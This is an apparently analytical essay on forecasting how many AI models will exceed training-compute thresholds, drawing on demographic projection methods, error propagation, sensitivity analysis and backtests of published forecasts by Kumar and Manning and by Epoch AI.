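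Most countries have no more than 12 five-year observations, too few to estimate the five parameters of the fertility decline reliably. The method therefore treats each country's parameters as draws from a worldwide distribution. This pulls the estimates for a country with little data towards the pattern in other countries.

Forecasters could treat AI developers in the same way. Epoch AI's growth estimate for OpenAI's flagship models is 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. If growth rates for 90% of large developers are assumed to lie between 3x and 8x, combining that range with Epoch AI's estimate on a log scale, weighted by precision, lowers the estimate for OpenAI to about 5.4x. The result depends mostly on the assumed range, which forecasters would have to estimate from far fewer large AI developers than there are countries.

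### When the past is uncertain too

The UN's 2015 method treated the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. According to Liu and Raftery, this is reasonable for about 80 countries with long-established, high-quality records of births and deaths. The other 120 or so rely largely on surveys, which can have serious errors. Surveys in some African countries, for example, have greatly underestimated fertility.

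Undisclosed training compute creates a similar problem. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed AI systems sampled, including all those released in 2026. A forecaster who starts from a guessed base figure but reports only the uncertainty in future growth makes the same mistake as a demographer who treats a survey as a complete register.

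Liu and Raftery add a layer to the model that describes how each source goes wrong:

observed value = true value + bias of the source + random error

The likely bias and the size of the random error depend on the quality of the data, including the type of source. The model estimates the true past values together with its other parameters. Each simulation draws a possible past and then a future that follows from it. When Liu and Raftery tested both methods on held-out data, the UN's intervals contained the true value somewhat less often than they should have. The new intervals came close to their stated coverage and were wider for countries that depend heavily on surveys.

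Epoch AI's seven tests of its benchmark method show what such a layer would look like for training compute. Averaged on a log scale, the estimates were 1.4 times too high. The random error around that average has a standard deviation of 0.80, or a 90% range of a factor of 3.7 either way. Correcting for the bias would lower the GPT-4o estimate from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But with only seven tests, the 90% interval for the bias runs from 0.8 to 2.6 times the true value, so there may be no bias. Two of the tests also use the same model.

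Liu and Raftery could measure bias because they had a reference for every country, the UN's own estimates, which they assumed were right on average. AI forecasters have a reference only for models with published inputs. If closed models score higher than these open models at the same compute, tests on the open models won't reveal the resulting error.

### Counting agents instead of models

Some population estimates for AI count running copies rather than models. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI population as a set of active AI systems and N(t) as the number of them at time t, so a million active copies of one model add a million to N(t).

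In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) summarises an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once if they use frontier models. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, about as much as four full-time employees, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents.

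These figures measure capacity. Li divides the total memory of the available hardware by the memory one agent needs, and whether anyone will want that many agents is an open question. The calculation doesn't include births, deaths or cohorts, and adding them wouldn't help much, because a company can start or stop an agent in moments. The number of agents can also rise quickly while the number of models stays the same. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that the number of AI chips can double in a year, which a human population cannot do.

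Longer-term forecasts of this kind are very uncertain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the number of digital minds in 2050 at anywhere from almost none to billions, with median estimates in the low billions. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what people will want and what society will accept, and hardware seems unlikely to be the limit.

### Where the analogy is weak

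Population forecasts do well over a decade or two partly because most of the people they count have already been born. If large AI models stay in service for about two years, hardly any of those in service at the end of 2029 exist yet. The number in service then depends almost entirely on future releases, which the cohort-component method takes as an input. The method is more useful for the next year or so, when many of the models in service will be ones that are already out today.

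Small numbers also make AI model counts hard to forecast. If developers release an average of 15 models a year near the frontier, chance alone would make the yearly number vary between about 9 and 22. For human births, random variation is negligible and measurement error matters much more. Alexander and Alkema (2021) report in *A Bayesian cohort component projection model to estimate adult populations* that two international groups used figures of 128.8 million and 141 million for the world's live births in 2016. That gap is about a thousand times the standard deviation expected from chance. Data for small regions are more volatile, which is one reason Alexander and Alkema tie their estimates for Kenyan counties to national totals and typical mortality patterns. AI forecasters have no such totals or patterns to constrain their estimates.

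The calculation of 9 to 22 also wrongly assumes that releases are independent. A few companies make the decisions, and one decision can affect many models. OpenAI scheduled six models or model families for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and Anthropic retired every Claude 3.x model within about seven months. A death rate calculated from either event would reflect only one company's policy at one time.

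These rates have to be estimated from a short record, which can mislead badly, as Swanson and Tayman's extinction forecast shows. The worldwide ratio of young children to adults fell 7.5% between 2019 and 2024. If it fell by the same percentage every five years, no humans would be left by 2394. New Scientist's *Feedback* (2025) reported scepticism about forecasting so far ahead from such a short period. The record for the largest AI models is about as short, since the first one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP came out in 2023.

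With so few models, a forecaster may do better to track each one individually. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) describes simulations that age people one at a time and interprets this as a small-scale version of the cohort-component method. A simulation of AI models could give each one its own compute estimate, developer and chance of retirement, and retire several at once when a company replaces a generation.

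Some retirement dates are already public. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days and publishes the earliest dates it might retire its current models. When forecasting a few months ahead, a forecaster can therefore know more about retirements (the deaths in this population) than about releases (the births).

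## How errors in the starting figures and growth rate change the forecast

Every projection of future releases starts from an estimated base figure and an assumed growth factor, and either can be wrong. An error in the base figure stays proportionally the same however far ahead the forecast goes, while an error in the growth factor compounds every year. Which error matters more depends on the forecast date and on whether the forecast is for the size of the largest training run or the number of models.

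### Errors in the largest run

Taking logarithms turns the growth formula into a sum:

ln C(T) = ln C₀ + T × ln g

C(T) is the compute of the largest run T years after the start date. If the errors in ln C₀ and ln g are independent, their variances add:

variance after T years = base variance + T² × growth variance

An error in ln g counts T times over, and variance is a squared quantity, so T appears squared.

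Suppose the largest run in mid-2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, with a 90% range of a factor of two either way. Suppose also that growth has a 90% range of 3x to 5x a year. The midpoint on a log scale is 3.9x, and the range extends a factor of 1.29 to each side. If both errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the two ranges combine directly:

ln F = √((ln 2)² + (T × ln 1.29)²)

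F is the factor either way that gives the forecast's 90% range.

| Years after mid-2025 | Base error alone | Growth error alone | Both | Growth's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 35% |
| 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 62% |
| 5.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 80% |

For about 2.7 years, until early 2028, the error in the starting figure adds more uncertainty to the forecast than the error in the growth rate. After that, the growth rate error adds more. At the end of 2028 the median is 5.7 × 10^28 FLOP, with a range from 1.8 × 10^28 to 1.8 × 10^29. Combining the low ends of both inputs, and then the high ends, would give a range from 1.2 × 10^28 to 2.8 × 10^29. That is too wide for a 90% interval, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

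Removing the error in just one input would still leave much of the uncertainty in the forecast. Knowing the base figure exactly would narrow the factor at the end of 2028 from 3.1 to 2.4, and knowing the growth rate exactly would narrow it to 2.0.

Ignoring the error in the base figure is a more serious mistake, especially for short forecasts. A forecaster who treats 5 × 10^26 as exact and reports only the growth error would publish "90%" ranges that contain the true value 81% of the time at 3.5 years and only 43% at one year. Liu and Raftery found the same effect in fertility forecasts, where allowing for errors in the past figures raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 86.7% to 94.5%, although the central forecasts barely improved.

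The switch at 2.7 years depends on the growth range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier language models, 4x to 6x, would delay the switch to 3.4 years, and the interval from one of its trend fits, 4.1x to 5.6x, to 4.4 years. Both intervals describe a past trend, so they are probably too narrow for future growth.

### When both figures come from the same data

The formula needs another term if the two errors are related. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the variance for any sum of two correlated inputs. For this projection it becomes:

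variance after T years = base variance + T² × growth variance + 2T × covariance

The covariance is positive if overestimates of the base figure tend to come with overestimates of the growth rate. This happens when a forecaster calculates growth by comparing the latest model with an earlier one. GPT-4 and Grok-3, for example, came out 23 months apart. If the estimate for Grok-3, the base figure, is twice the true value, the annual growth factor is 1.4 times too high, and after another 3.5 years the forecast is about seven times too high. If the comparison instead covers the 62 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the same twofold error in the later model makes the forecast 3.2 times too high.

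An error in the earlier model's estimate has the opposite effect. If the GPT-4 estimate is twice the true value, growth since GPT-4 looks too slow, and the forecast from Grok-3 is about 3.5 times too low.

Fitting a line through several models reduces the errors in the starting figure and growth rate, but the two errors remain correlated. In the earlier fit to five models from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the correlation between the line's height in mid-2025 and its slope is 0.72, assuming equal and independent errors in the five points. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.7 widens the 90% range at 3.5 years from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 4.3. A forecaster who takes the starting figure from a chip count and the growth rate from data-centre plans can reasonably leave out the correlation.

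### Wrong averages and yearly shocks

A growth rate can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the average, or because particular years turn out faster or slower than average. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separate the two in a study of how the costs of 53 technologies fell over time. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years start from wherever the shock left it. Apart from a correction for short data series, the variance of the forecast error is:

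K² × (T + T²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average. The T²/m part comes from error in the estimated growth rate, as in the formula above. The T part comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, so it would remain even if the forecaster knew the average exactly. The two parts are equal when T equals m, so with five past changes, future shocks add more error than the estimated growth rate does in forecasts of less than five years.

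A range of 3x to 5x a year already includes these shocks if it describes average growth over the whole forecast period. If it describes only the long-run average, the forecaster has to add K² × T to the variance. With K at 0.3, an illustrative value, growth in a typical year is within about 35% of its average, and the range at 3.5 years widens from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 4.3. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so it would be risky to assume a small K for training compute.

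A simulation can instead understate the uncertainty if it draws a new growth factor between 3x and 5x every year, because fast and slow years partly cancel. After 3.5 years, uncertainty in growth alone then contributes a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.4 if one growth factor applies to every year. Kumar and Manning add noise to their growth factor, but they don't make clear whether one draw applies to all the years in a run.

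### Crossing dates

Forecasters often want to know when the largest run will pass a given amount of compute, A. Solving the growth formula for time gives:

t = ln(A / C₀) / ln g

If the base figure is wrong by a factor f and compute grows by a factor g each year, the predicted date for reaching a given amount of compute moves by ln f / ln g years. The predicted date is too early if the base figure is too high. At 4.6x a year, a twofold error moves the date by one doubling time, about five and a half months, whichever amount the forecaster chose.

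An error in the growth rate shifts later dates more than earlier ones. Starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, the largest training run passes 10^28 FLOP in May 2027 at 5x growth a year and in March 2028 at 3x, ten months apart. It passes 10^29 in October 2028 or April 2030, 18 months apart. The effect is also asymmetric, since 3x growth delays the central 10^28 date of September 2027 by about six months, while 5x growth brings it forward by about four. When uncertainty in the starting figure is included, the 90% range for that date is February 2027 to June 2028.

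The date when two trends meet is much harder to predict. Epoch AI's estimate of when the typical frontier run will last a full year depends on one line rising 4.8x a year and another rising 3.2x. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of only 1.5 a year, so a twofold error in the height of either line moves the meeting point by about 20 months. The growth rates are also uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slower one, 2.3x to 4.3x, overlaps the interval for the faster one. This helps explain why one of its intervals for the date is ten years wide.

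### From compute to counts

The same errors can have a large or a small effect on the number of models, depending on how the forecaster turns compute into a count. The simplest count model assumes that the total grows by a constant factor r each year:

N(T) = N₀ × r^T

If the starting count N₀ is 25% too high, every later count is also 25% too high. An error in the growth rate r has an effect that grows over time. Starting from the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, r = 1.5 gives 167 models four years later and r = 2 gives 528, which is 3.2 times as many. The gap between these two forecasts passes 25% after about nine months.

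Kumar and Manning's median forecasts show how easily a forecaster could choose the wrong growth rate r. Their total number of models grows 1.96-fold in 2025 but only 1.41-fold in 2028. Holding the 2025 rate for all four years would give 339 models at the end of 2028, about twice their median of 165.

The short formula for the budget-division method gives the count as ln(M/T) / s, where T is the threshold, M is the largest run and s is that run's share of the year's training compute. The count therefore depends on M only through its logarithm. With s at 0.158, a twofold error in M adds or removes ln 2 / 0.158, or about 4.4 models a year. Over four years that is about 18 models, or 11% of the median for 10^25 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year instead of 3x adds about three models in the first year and 32 over four years. Neither change affects a count relative to the frontier.

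This result assumes that the error affects the largest run and total training compute equally, so the largest run's share of the total stays the same. If only the estimate of the largest run is wrong, the share is also wrong, and the model counts change much more. The 2028 forecast has a largest run of 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP and 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run and the total are both twice as high, there are 52 new models. If only the largest run is twice as high, there are 26, because less compute is left for the others. The number within a factor of ten of the largest run also falls by about half, from about 15 to 7. A forecaster should therefore check how the estimate of the largest run relates to the estimate of the total before assuming that a frontier-relative count is stable.

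### Kumar and Manning's alternative assumptions

Kumar and Manning rerun their simulation with several inputs changed. The table gives the median number of models at the end of 2028, with the 90% interval for the lowest threshold in brackets.

| Assumption changed | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 165 (103–306) | 81 | 27 |
| 10% weight on the historical growth rate | 150 (88–268) | 64 | 15 |
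| 33% weight | 178 (106–305) | 87 | 30 |
| 50% weight | 195 (115–363) | 101 | 41 |
| All largest model shares equally likely | 137 (88–287) | 68 | 26 |
| Larger share of compute for training | 221 (132–380) | 105 | 40 |
| Allocation gradient of 0.5 to 0.7 | 359 (205–637) | 113 | 26 |

The baseline forecast puts a 25% weight on the historical growth rate of 6.3x and 75% on Dean's 3.4x. (The caption for the 10% case has the two weights reversed.) Raising the weight on the historical rate from 10% to 50% increases the central growth factor from 3.7x to 4.85x. By 2028, this makes total compute almost four times as large, but the number of models above 10^25 FLOP only 1.3 times as high. The number above 10^27 FLOP, a threshold much closer to the frontier, is 2.7 times as high.

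The gradient has the reverse pattern, since a gradient of 0.5 to 0.7 more than doubles the count above 10^25 FLOP but hardly changes the count above 10^27. The median count above 10^25 rises to 359, which is above the top of the baseline's 90% interval. Kumar and Manning suggest a lower gradient as a possible correction for small models missing from Epoch AI's data, although they don't know what value would be right. For a count at the EU threshold, accounting for these missing models is probably more important than refining the growth rate.

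The larger training share comes from GATE, an economic model of AI built by Epoch AI, which puts 90% of compute into training in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026 to 2028. Kumar and Manning think its figures may include experiments. Almost half of the 56 extra models appear by the end of 2024, when this version has 46 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. The simulation fixes the largest run of 2024 at GPT-4o's size, so the extra training compute can only go to more models. The number of new models that year rises 2.2-fold, from 19 to 42, which is almost the same as the 2.25-fold increase in the training share. The figure of 221 therefore deserves less weight than the others.

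### Epoch AI's ranking of inputs

Epoch AI tested its sampling method by moving one input at a time from a low value to a high value and recording the percentage change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The low and high values were the conservative and aggressive values for the three inputs that differ between its scenarios, and the 10th and 90th percentiles for hardware price-performance and run length.

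At first, the number of models near the largest run has a very strong effect on the forecast. By 2030 it is relatively unimportant, because the largest run is well past 10^26 FLOP in all three scenarios and most models above that threshold are no longer near the frontier. The total number of notable models becomes more important over the same period, as 10^26 FLOP goes from the frontier to an average size. The shape of the size distribution matters throughout. Investment has a smaller but still significant effect, and hardware price-performance and run length have very little.

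This order depends partly on the ranges that Epoch AI chose. To test the size distribution, Epoch AI compared its shape in 2010 with its shape in 2017. It picked those years because they were so different, so the comparison isn't equivalent to a 10th-to-90th percentile range. Epoch AI says hardware and run length rank low because their uncertainty spans a factor of 3 to 10, against about 300 for investment in 2030. But its own scenarios for 2030 investment, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, differ by a factor of only 33, which is still wider than the range for hardware and run length.

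The effect of investment also depends on the compute threshold. The sampling method can't count more models than the total number of notable models, which limits how much investment can change the count above 10^26 FLOP. Investment would probably rank much higher in a test at 10^28 FLOP, where the count depends on when the first few runs of that size take place.

### Testing one input at a time

Forecasters often use "sensitivity analysis" for two different calculations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the forecast is, from sensitivity analysis, which divides that uncertainty among the inputs. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals are an uncertainty analysis, and Epoch AI's ranking is a simple form of sensitivity analysis.

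One-at-a-time tests like Epoch AI's are popular because they are easy to interpret. If only one input changes, it must have caused any change in the result. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of investment models, describes these tests as the simplest and most common approach.

For the largest run, testing one input at a time is enough, because the projection is a sum on a log scale and each input has the same effect whatever the others are. For model counts, the effect of one input depends on the others. In the short formula for 2028, lowering the gradient from 1 to 0.9 adds 16 models above 10^25 FLOP, and halving the largest model share adds 39. Adding these separate effects to the original 48 gives 103 models, but making both changes together gives 112. The other nine come from the interaction between the two inputs, which can't be detected by testing each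 one separately.

Testing an input only at the two ends of its range can also miss higher or lower results in between. Analysts often show these tests in a tornado diagram, a bar chart in which each input's bar runs from the low result to the high one. Suppose developers use 2 × 10^27 FLOP on released models in a year. The formula gives no models above 10^26 FLOP if the largest run's share of that compute is 0.05, and 4.6 if it is 0.5, so the bar runs from 0 to 4.6. But a share of 0.136 gives 7.4, which is outside the bar.

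Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much is missed by testing one input at a time. If each input's range is one side of a cube, the tests start at the centre and move straight towards the faces, so they never leave the sphere that just fits inside. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills 0.25%. For the six inputs in Epoch AI's projection, the same calculation gives 8%, and the untested combinations include those in which several inputs are extreme together. Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found one-at-a-time sensitivity tests in about a third, although they could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth.

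### Simulating all the inputs together

A joint simulation draws a value for every input at once, calculates the forecast and repeats this thousands of times. It covers the whole cube, but it can still give the wrong range if it draws related inputs separately. The following version keeps them together:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    shared = one random error for all benchmark-based estimates
    for each model in the data:
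        x = log of its estimate + its own random error
        if the estimate came from benchmarks: x = x + shared
    fit a line to the largest models' x values against release date
    base   = height of that line at the start date
    growth = slope of the same line
    share, gradient = the pair from one past year, chosen at random
    total  = number of x values above the log of the threshold
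    shocks = 0
    for each forecast year:
        shocks  = shocks + a new random shock
        largest = base + growth × years since start + shocks
        total   = total + new models(largest, share, gradient)
    save the inputs and the total
report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the total
```

The base figure and growth rate come from the same fitted line, so a high sampled value for Grok 4's compute raises both. The shared error also links both to the starting count. If benchmark scores overstate compute, fewer models are above the threshold today than estimated, and the largest run may be smaller too. Sampling the base figure and growth rate from two separately published intervals would lose these links. Epoch AI's bootstrap for the date when training runs reach a year in length preserves a similar link by refitting both trends to each resample.

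The forecast range also depends on how often the simulation draws a new share and gradient. Here, each run keeps one pair for all forecast years, which assumes that a concentrated market stays concentrated. Drawing a new pair every year would give a narrower range, because high and low years would cancel. With only six usable years of historical data, it's hard to say which is more realistic.

### Dividing the variance among the inputs

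Variance-based methods use the results of a joint simulation to work out how much each input contributes. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol' index:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the forecast and X is one input. E[Y | X] is the average forecast for a given value of X, with the other inputs still varying. The index is the share of the forecast's variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of X. In the worked example with independent errors, the index at 3.5 years is 38% for the base figure and 62% for growth.

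The short formula gives a rough breakdown of the variance in Kumar and Manning's forecast of new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. On a log scale, about 86% comes from the largest model share, 11% from the allocation gradient and 3% from growth in compute. Growth's share is this small even if an error in the growth rate persists for all five years from 2023. Estimating growth rates more precisely therefore does little to narrow the forecast for this count.

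These percentages apply only to the input ranges used in the simulation. The training share accounts for none of the variance because Kumar and Manning hold it fixed, and the gradient accounts for little because it varies only between 0.9 and 1.1. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to narrow the input ranges when honestly chosen ranges give an inconveniently wide result. They recommend checking for this whenever a model informs policy.

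Correlated inputs make the indices harder to interpret. Learning that the base figure is too high also suggests that growth is too high, so each index includes some of the other input's effect. Another measure, the total index, counts only the variance that remains for an input once all the others are known. Iooss and Prieur compare both with Shapley effects, which borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among several players. Their formulas give these results for the worked example at 3.5 years, with a correlation of 0.7:

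| Measure | Base figure | Growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 81% | 89% | 170% |
| Total index | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| Shapley effect | 46% | 54% | 100% |

Only the Shapley effects add up to 100%, because they split the shared part equally between the two inputs. That makes them the easiest to rank, but the first-order index, not the Shapley effect, measures how much the range would narrow if one input were known. Here, the first-order index supports getting better evidence about either input, because a reliable figure for the latest large run would also correct the growth rate fitted to it. Iooss and Prieur point out that an input can have a Shapley effect above zero without appearing in the model, as long as it is correlated with one that does.

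## Testing the forecasts against what happened

The ranges in these forecasts depend on assumptions about the inputs, and the main way to check those assumptions is to compare the forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster can run the method on past years or wait for the forecast years to arrive. Both count projections did reasonably well on past data, but the tests were easy. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 would be a harder test if developers published enough data to score them.

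### Kumar and Manning's check on 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every recorded count fell inside the 90% interval. A failure would have been a serious problem for the method, but passing is only weak evidence that it works, because they chose the ranges for the allocation gradient and the largest model share from 2017 to 2023 data. Four of the six usable values of the share come from the test years.

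Some of the intervals were also wide, so the recorded counts were likely to fall inside them. Even without wide intervals, there was little room for error in 2023 once the year's total compute was known. The models recorded that year used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total. With that total, the short formula gives between 3 and 5 models above 10^25 FLOP for any largest model share from 0.1 to 0.5, and the recorded number was 4. A forecaster looking ahead to 2028 would have to estimate the total as well.

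Four years are also too few to show whether 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. If they do, and the years are independent, there is a 66% chance that all four outcomes fall inside. If the intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time, that chance is still 24%. Checking several thresholds in the same year adds less evidence than it seems to, because the counts come from the same models.

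The simulated figure for 2024 is a slightly better test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out when they fitted the method. But they set the largest training run of 2024 to the estimate for GPT-4o, and they knew the count before they published. Their median is 19 new models above 10^25 FLOP, while the count they had at the time implies 20 and the June 2025 list has 17.

### Epoch AI's backtests

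Epoch AI tested its projection by fitting a trend to data up to a cutoff year and predicting the number of new models in 2024. With a cutoff of 2022, the predictions were off by 5 models on average across the four highest compute thresholds. With a cutoff of 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5.

Whether an error of 5 models is large depends on the threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, where the June 2025 list has 17 models from 2024, it would be about 30% of the count. At 10^26 FLOP, where the list has none from that year, a prediction of 5 would be badly wrong. The averages also don't show whether the predictions were mostly too high or too low.

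The backtests left out much of the method because they extrapolated the average trend in training compute directly instead of calculating it from hardware investment and the distribution of compute. They therefore can't show whether someone in 2022 could have predicted the cost of the largest cluster. Epoch AI writes that its assumptions about the size distribution held up fairly well in backtesting, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the test.

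Both backtests use 2024 as the only test year, and the data for that year were probably still missing late entries when Epoch AI published the results in May 2025. The data for earlier years include models and compute estimates that Epoch AI added over the three years after 2022, which a forecaster in 2022 wouldn't have had. A stricter backtest would estimate every input only from copies of the database saved in 2019 and 2022.

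### The forecasts for the end of 2025

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025 and Epoch AI published its own in May, so the end of 2025 is the first date on which both can be tested.

| Threshold | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median | Known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | | 33 in June 2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 10 | 3, including Grok 4 |

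The last column counts models only to about mid-2025, not to the end of the year, because the November 2026 copy of Epoch AI's list still stops there. Grok 4 was added later from a separate estimate.

Scoring the forecasts fairly also requires separating new releases from changes to old estimates. Eleven new models above 10^25 FLOP were released between mid-February and June 2025, but the total count rose by only nine, from 24 to 33, because the number of older models fell by two. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 22 new models in 2025, and 12 of the models on the list date from the first half of the year, so releases were roughly on pace.

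The year-end count of models above 10^25 FLOP almost certainly falls inside the forecast interval. The June count was already above the lower end, and passing the upper end would take more than five new models a month for the rest of the year. Fewer would be enough if most of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out were also above the threshold. This is only a modest success for the forecast, because the count was already 30 when Kumar and Manning published, two short of the interval's lower end of 32.

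A straight-line forecast would have done about as well as Kumar and Manning's. Starting from 24 models and adding two a month gives 48 at the end of 2025, 72 at the end of 2026 and 120 at the end of 2028. Their medians for those dates are 45, 77 and 165, and the straight line stays inside their 90% intervals throughout. Every outcome could therefore fall inside the intervals even if releases don't speed up as they predict. Comparing the number of new releases each year with the yearly increases in their medians would be more informative.

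At 10^26 FLOP, whether the forecast was correct depends on how the scorer counts individual models. Counting Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 gives three, which is just inside the interval. If xAI made Grok 4 by further training Grok-3, the two count as one model under Epoch AI's rule and the total is two. Also excluding Claude Opus 4, because its estimate is speculative, leaves one. The total could also be higher, because GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, has about a one-in-three chance of being above 10^26 if its 90% range is a factor of five either way.

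Statisticians often score intervals with a rule that penalises both width and misses. For a 90% interval it is:

score = (upper end − lower end) + 20 × distance outside the interval

Lower scores are better. For the interval from 3 to 11, the score is 8 if the outcome is three models, 28 if it is two and 48 if it is one. A single disputed model can therefore change the score by 20, which is more than the interval's full width of 8.

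### Fewer large runs or fewer estimates

The known count of models above 10^26 FLOP is well below both medians. Developers may have trained fewer very large models than the forecasts assumed, or they may have trained many but published too little for anyone to estimate the compute.

The evidence behind the estimates has become weaker. On the June 2025 list, Epoch AI labels three of the 21 models from 2024 or earlier as speculative, and seven of the 12 from 2025. Excluding the speculative models reverses the apparent trend. Releases above 10^25 FLOP rose from 1.4 a month in 2024 to 2 a month in early 2025 when every model is counted, but fell from 1.2 a month to 0.8 without the speculative ones.

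To see how much the missing estimates matter at 10^26 FLOP, suppose that exactly three models have published estimates above this threshold and that every model was equally likely to get a published estimate.

| Share of models with an estimate | Implied true count | Chance of 3 or fewer estimates if the true count is 7 | Same, if the true count is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 4 | 3% | 0.1% |
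| 50% | 6 | 50% | 17% |
| 30% | 10 | 87% | 65% |

If coverage was nearly complete, both medians were much too high. If it was 50%, Kumar and Manning's median looks about right, and if it was 30%, the three known models are consistent with Epoch AI's median of 10. Costa's sample had estimates for 8 of 27 closed systems, or 30%, but it included systems from 2026 and wasn't limited to the largest models, so coverage for 2025 may have been higher.

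Some evidence suggests that developers held back from large runs. Transformer reports that the big companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that a developer wants to get the algorithms right before betting on a large run. Grok 4 was a discouraging example because xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

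Developers had enough hardware for more training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had somewhat under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days at 40% utilisation, so a tenth of those chips could finish one in little more than a week. It would be surprising if only three models had passed the threshold by then, but public data are not enough to tell whether the true number was closer to 5 or 15.

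Whether Epoch AI's forecast was right also depends on which models it counts. In one place, Epoch AI describes its counts as covering notable models "where we can estimate training compute". On that definition, the projection was wrong to assume that the number of models with estimates would keep growing 18% a year. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes the population as models that would hypothetically enter the notable models dataset after release. That would include undisclosed runs, so nobody can yet score the forecast.

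### The forecasts for the end of 2026

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (interval 12 to 38). The year isn't over, but the count above 10^25 already looks likely to fall within its interval. One new model a month after June 2025 would bring the total to 51, the bottom of the interval, and two a month would bring it to 69.

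The count at 10^26 FLOP would have to rise from the three known models to at least 12 to reach the forecast's interval. Epoch AI's July 2026 summary gives only the largest known run, which was still Grok 4, so some of the other nine may already have compute estimates. But none of the 2026 systems in Costa's sample had one. If scorers accept only published estimates, the forecast will probably be scored as a large overestimate, as will Epoch AI's median of 30. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, has 10 models by then and would also look too high.

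At 10^27 FLOP, the missing estimates make Kumar and Manning's forecast more likely to be scored as correct. Their interval for the end of 2026 is 0 to 5, so the forecast would count as a success even if no developer disclosed such a run that year.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a public forecasting question that sets rules in advance for many of these problems. It opened in September 2025 and covers models trained with at least 10^27 FLOP and published before 1 June 2027. A developer's statement takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate, and Epoch AI's confidence grades don't affect the resolution. If a model comes out without compute information, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate. They then resolve the question as of the model's publication date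 and don't score forecasts made after that date.

Ignoring the confidence grades is sensible, because a rule that accepted only confident estimates would probably resolve the question as "No" whatever developers did. The drawback is that an estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP would resolve it as "Yes" even if the true figure might be 30 times lower.

The rule for missing estimates has a gap because the administrators turn to outside experts only if Epoch AI stops providing estimates altogether. If Epoch AI keeps estimating other models but leaves the largest one blank, as it did with eight of the 33 models on its 2025 list, the administrators have no estimate and no deadline after which they can stop waiting for one. The question resolves as "Yes" only if a qualifying model comes out and a usable figure follows, so a forecaster who is 95% sure of the first and 85% sure that the second will follow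 should answer 81%.

That is the crowd's figure for US developers in December 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The figure for non-US developers was 55%, which seems high because the largest non-US model on Epoch AI's 2025 list, GLM-4-Plus, used about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 28 times less than the 10^27 FLOP the question requires. Hardware wouldn't rule out a run of that size, though. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, and a four-month run of 10^27 FLOP would need roughly 240,000 H100s.

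The RAND Forecasting Initiative will void the question if new information shows that a model from before September 2025 had already reached 10^27 FLOP. Doubling the estimate for Grok 4 would be enough. Its filter for US models in the dataset selects records that list only the United States, and its filter for non-US models selects records that don't list the United States at all, so a joint project between a US and a British company would match neither.

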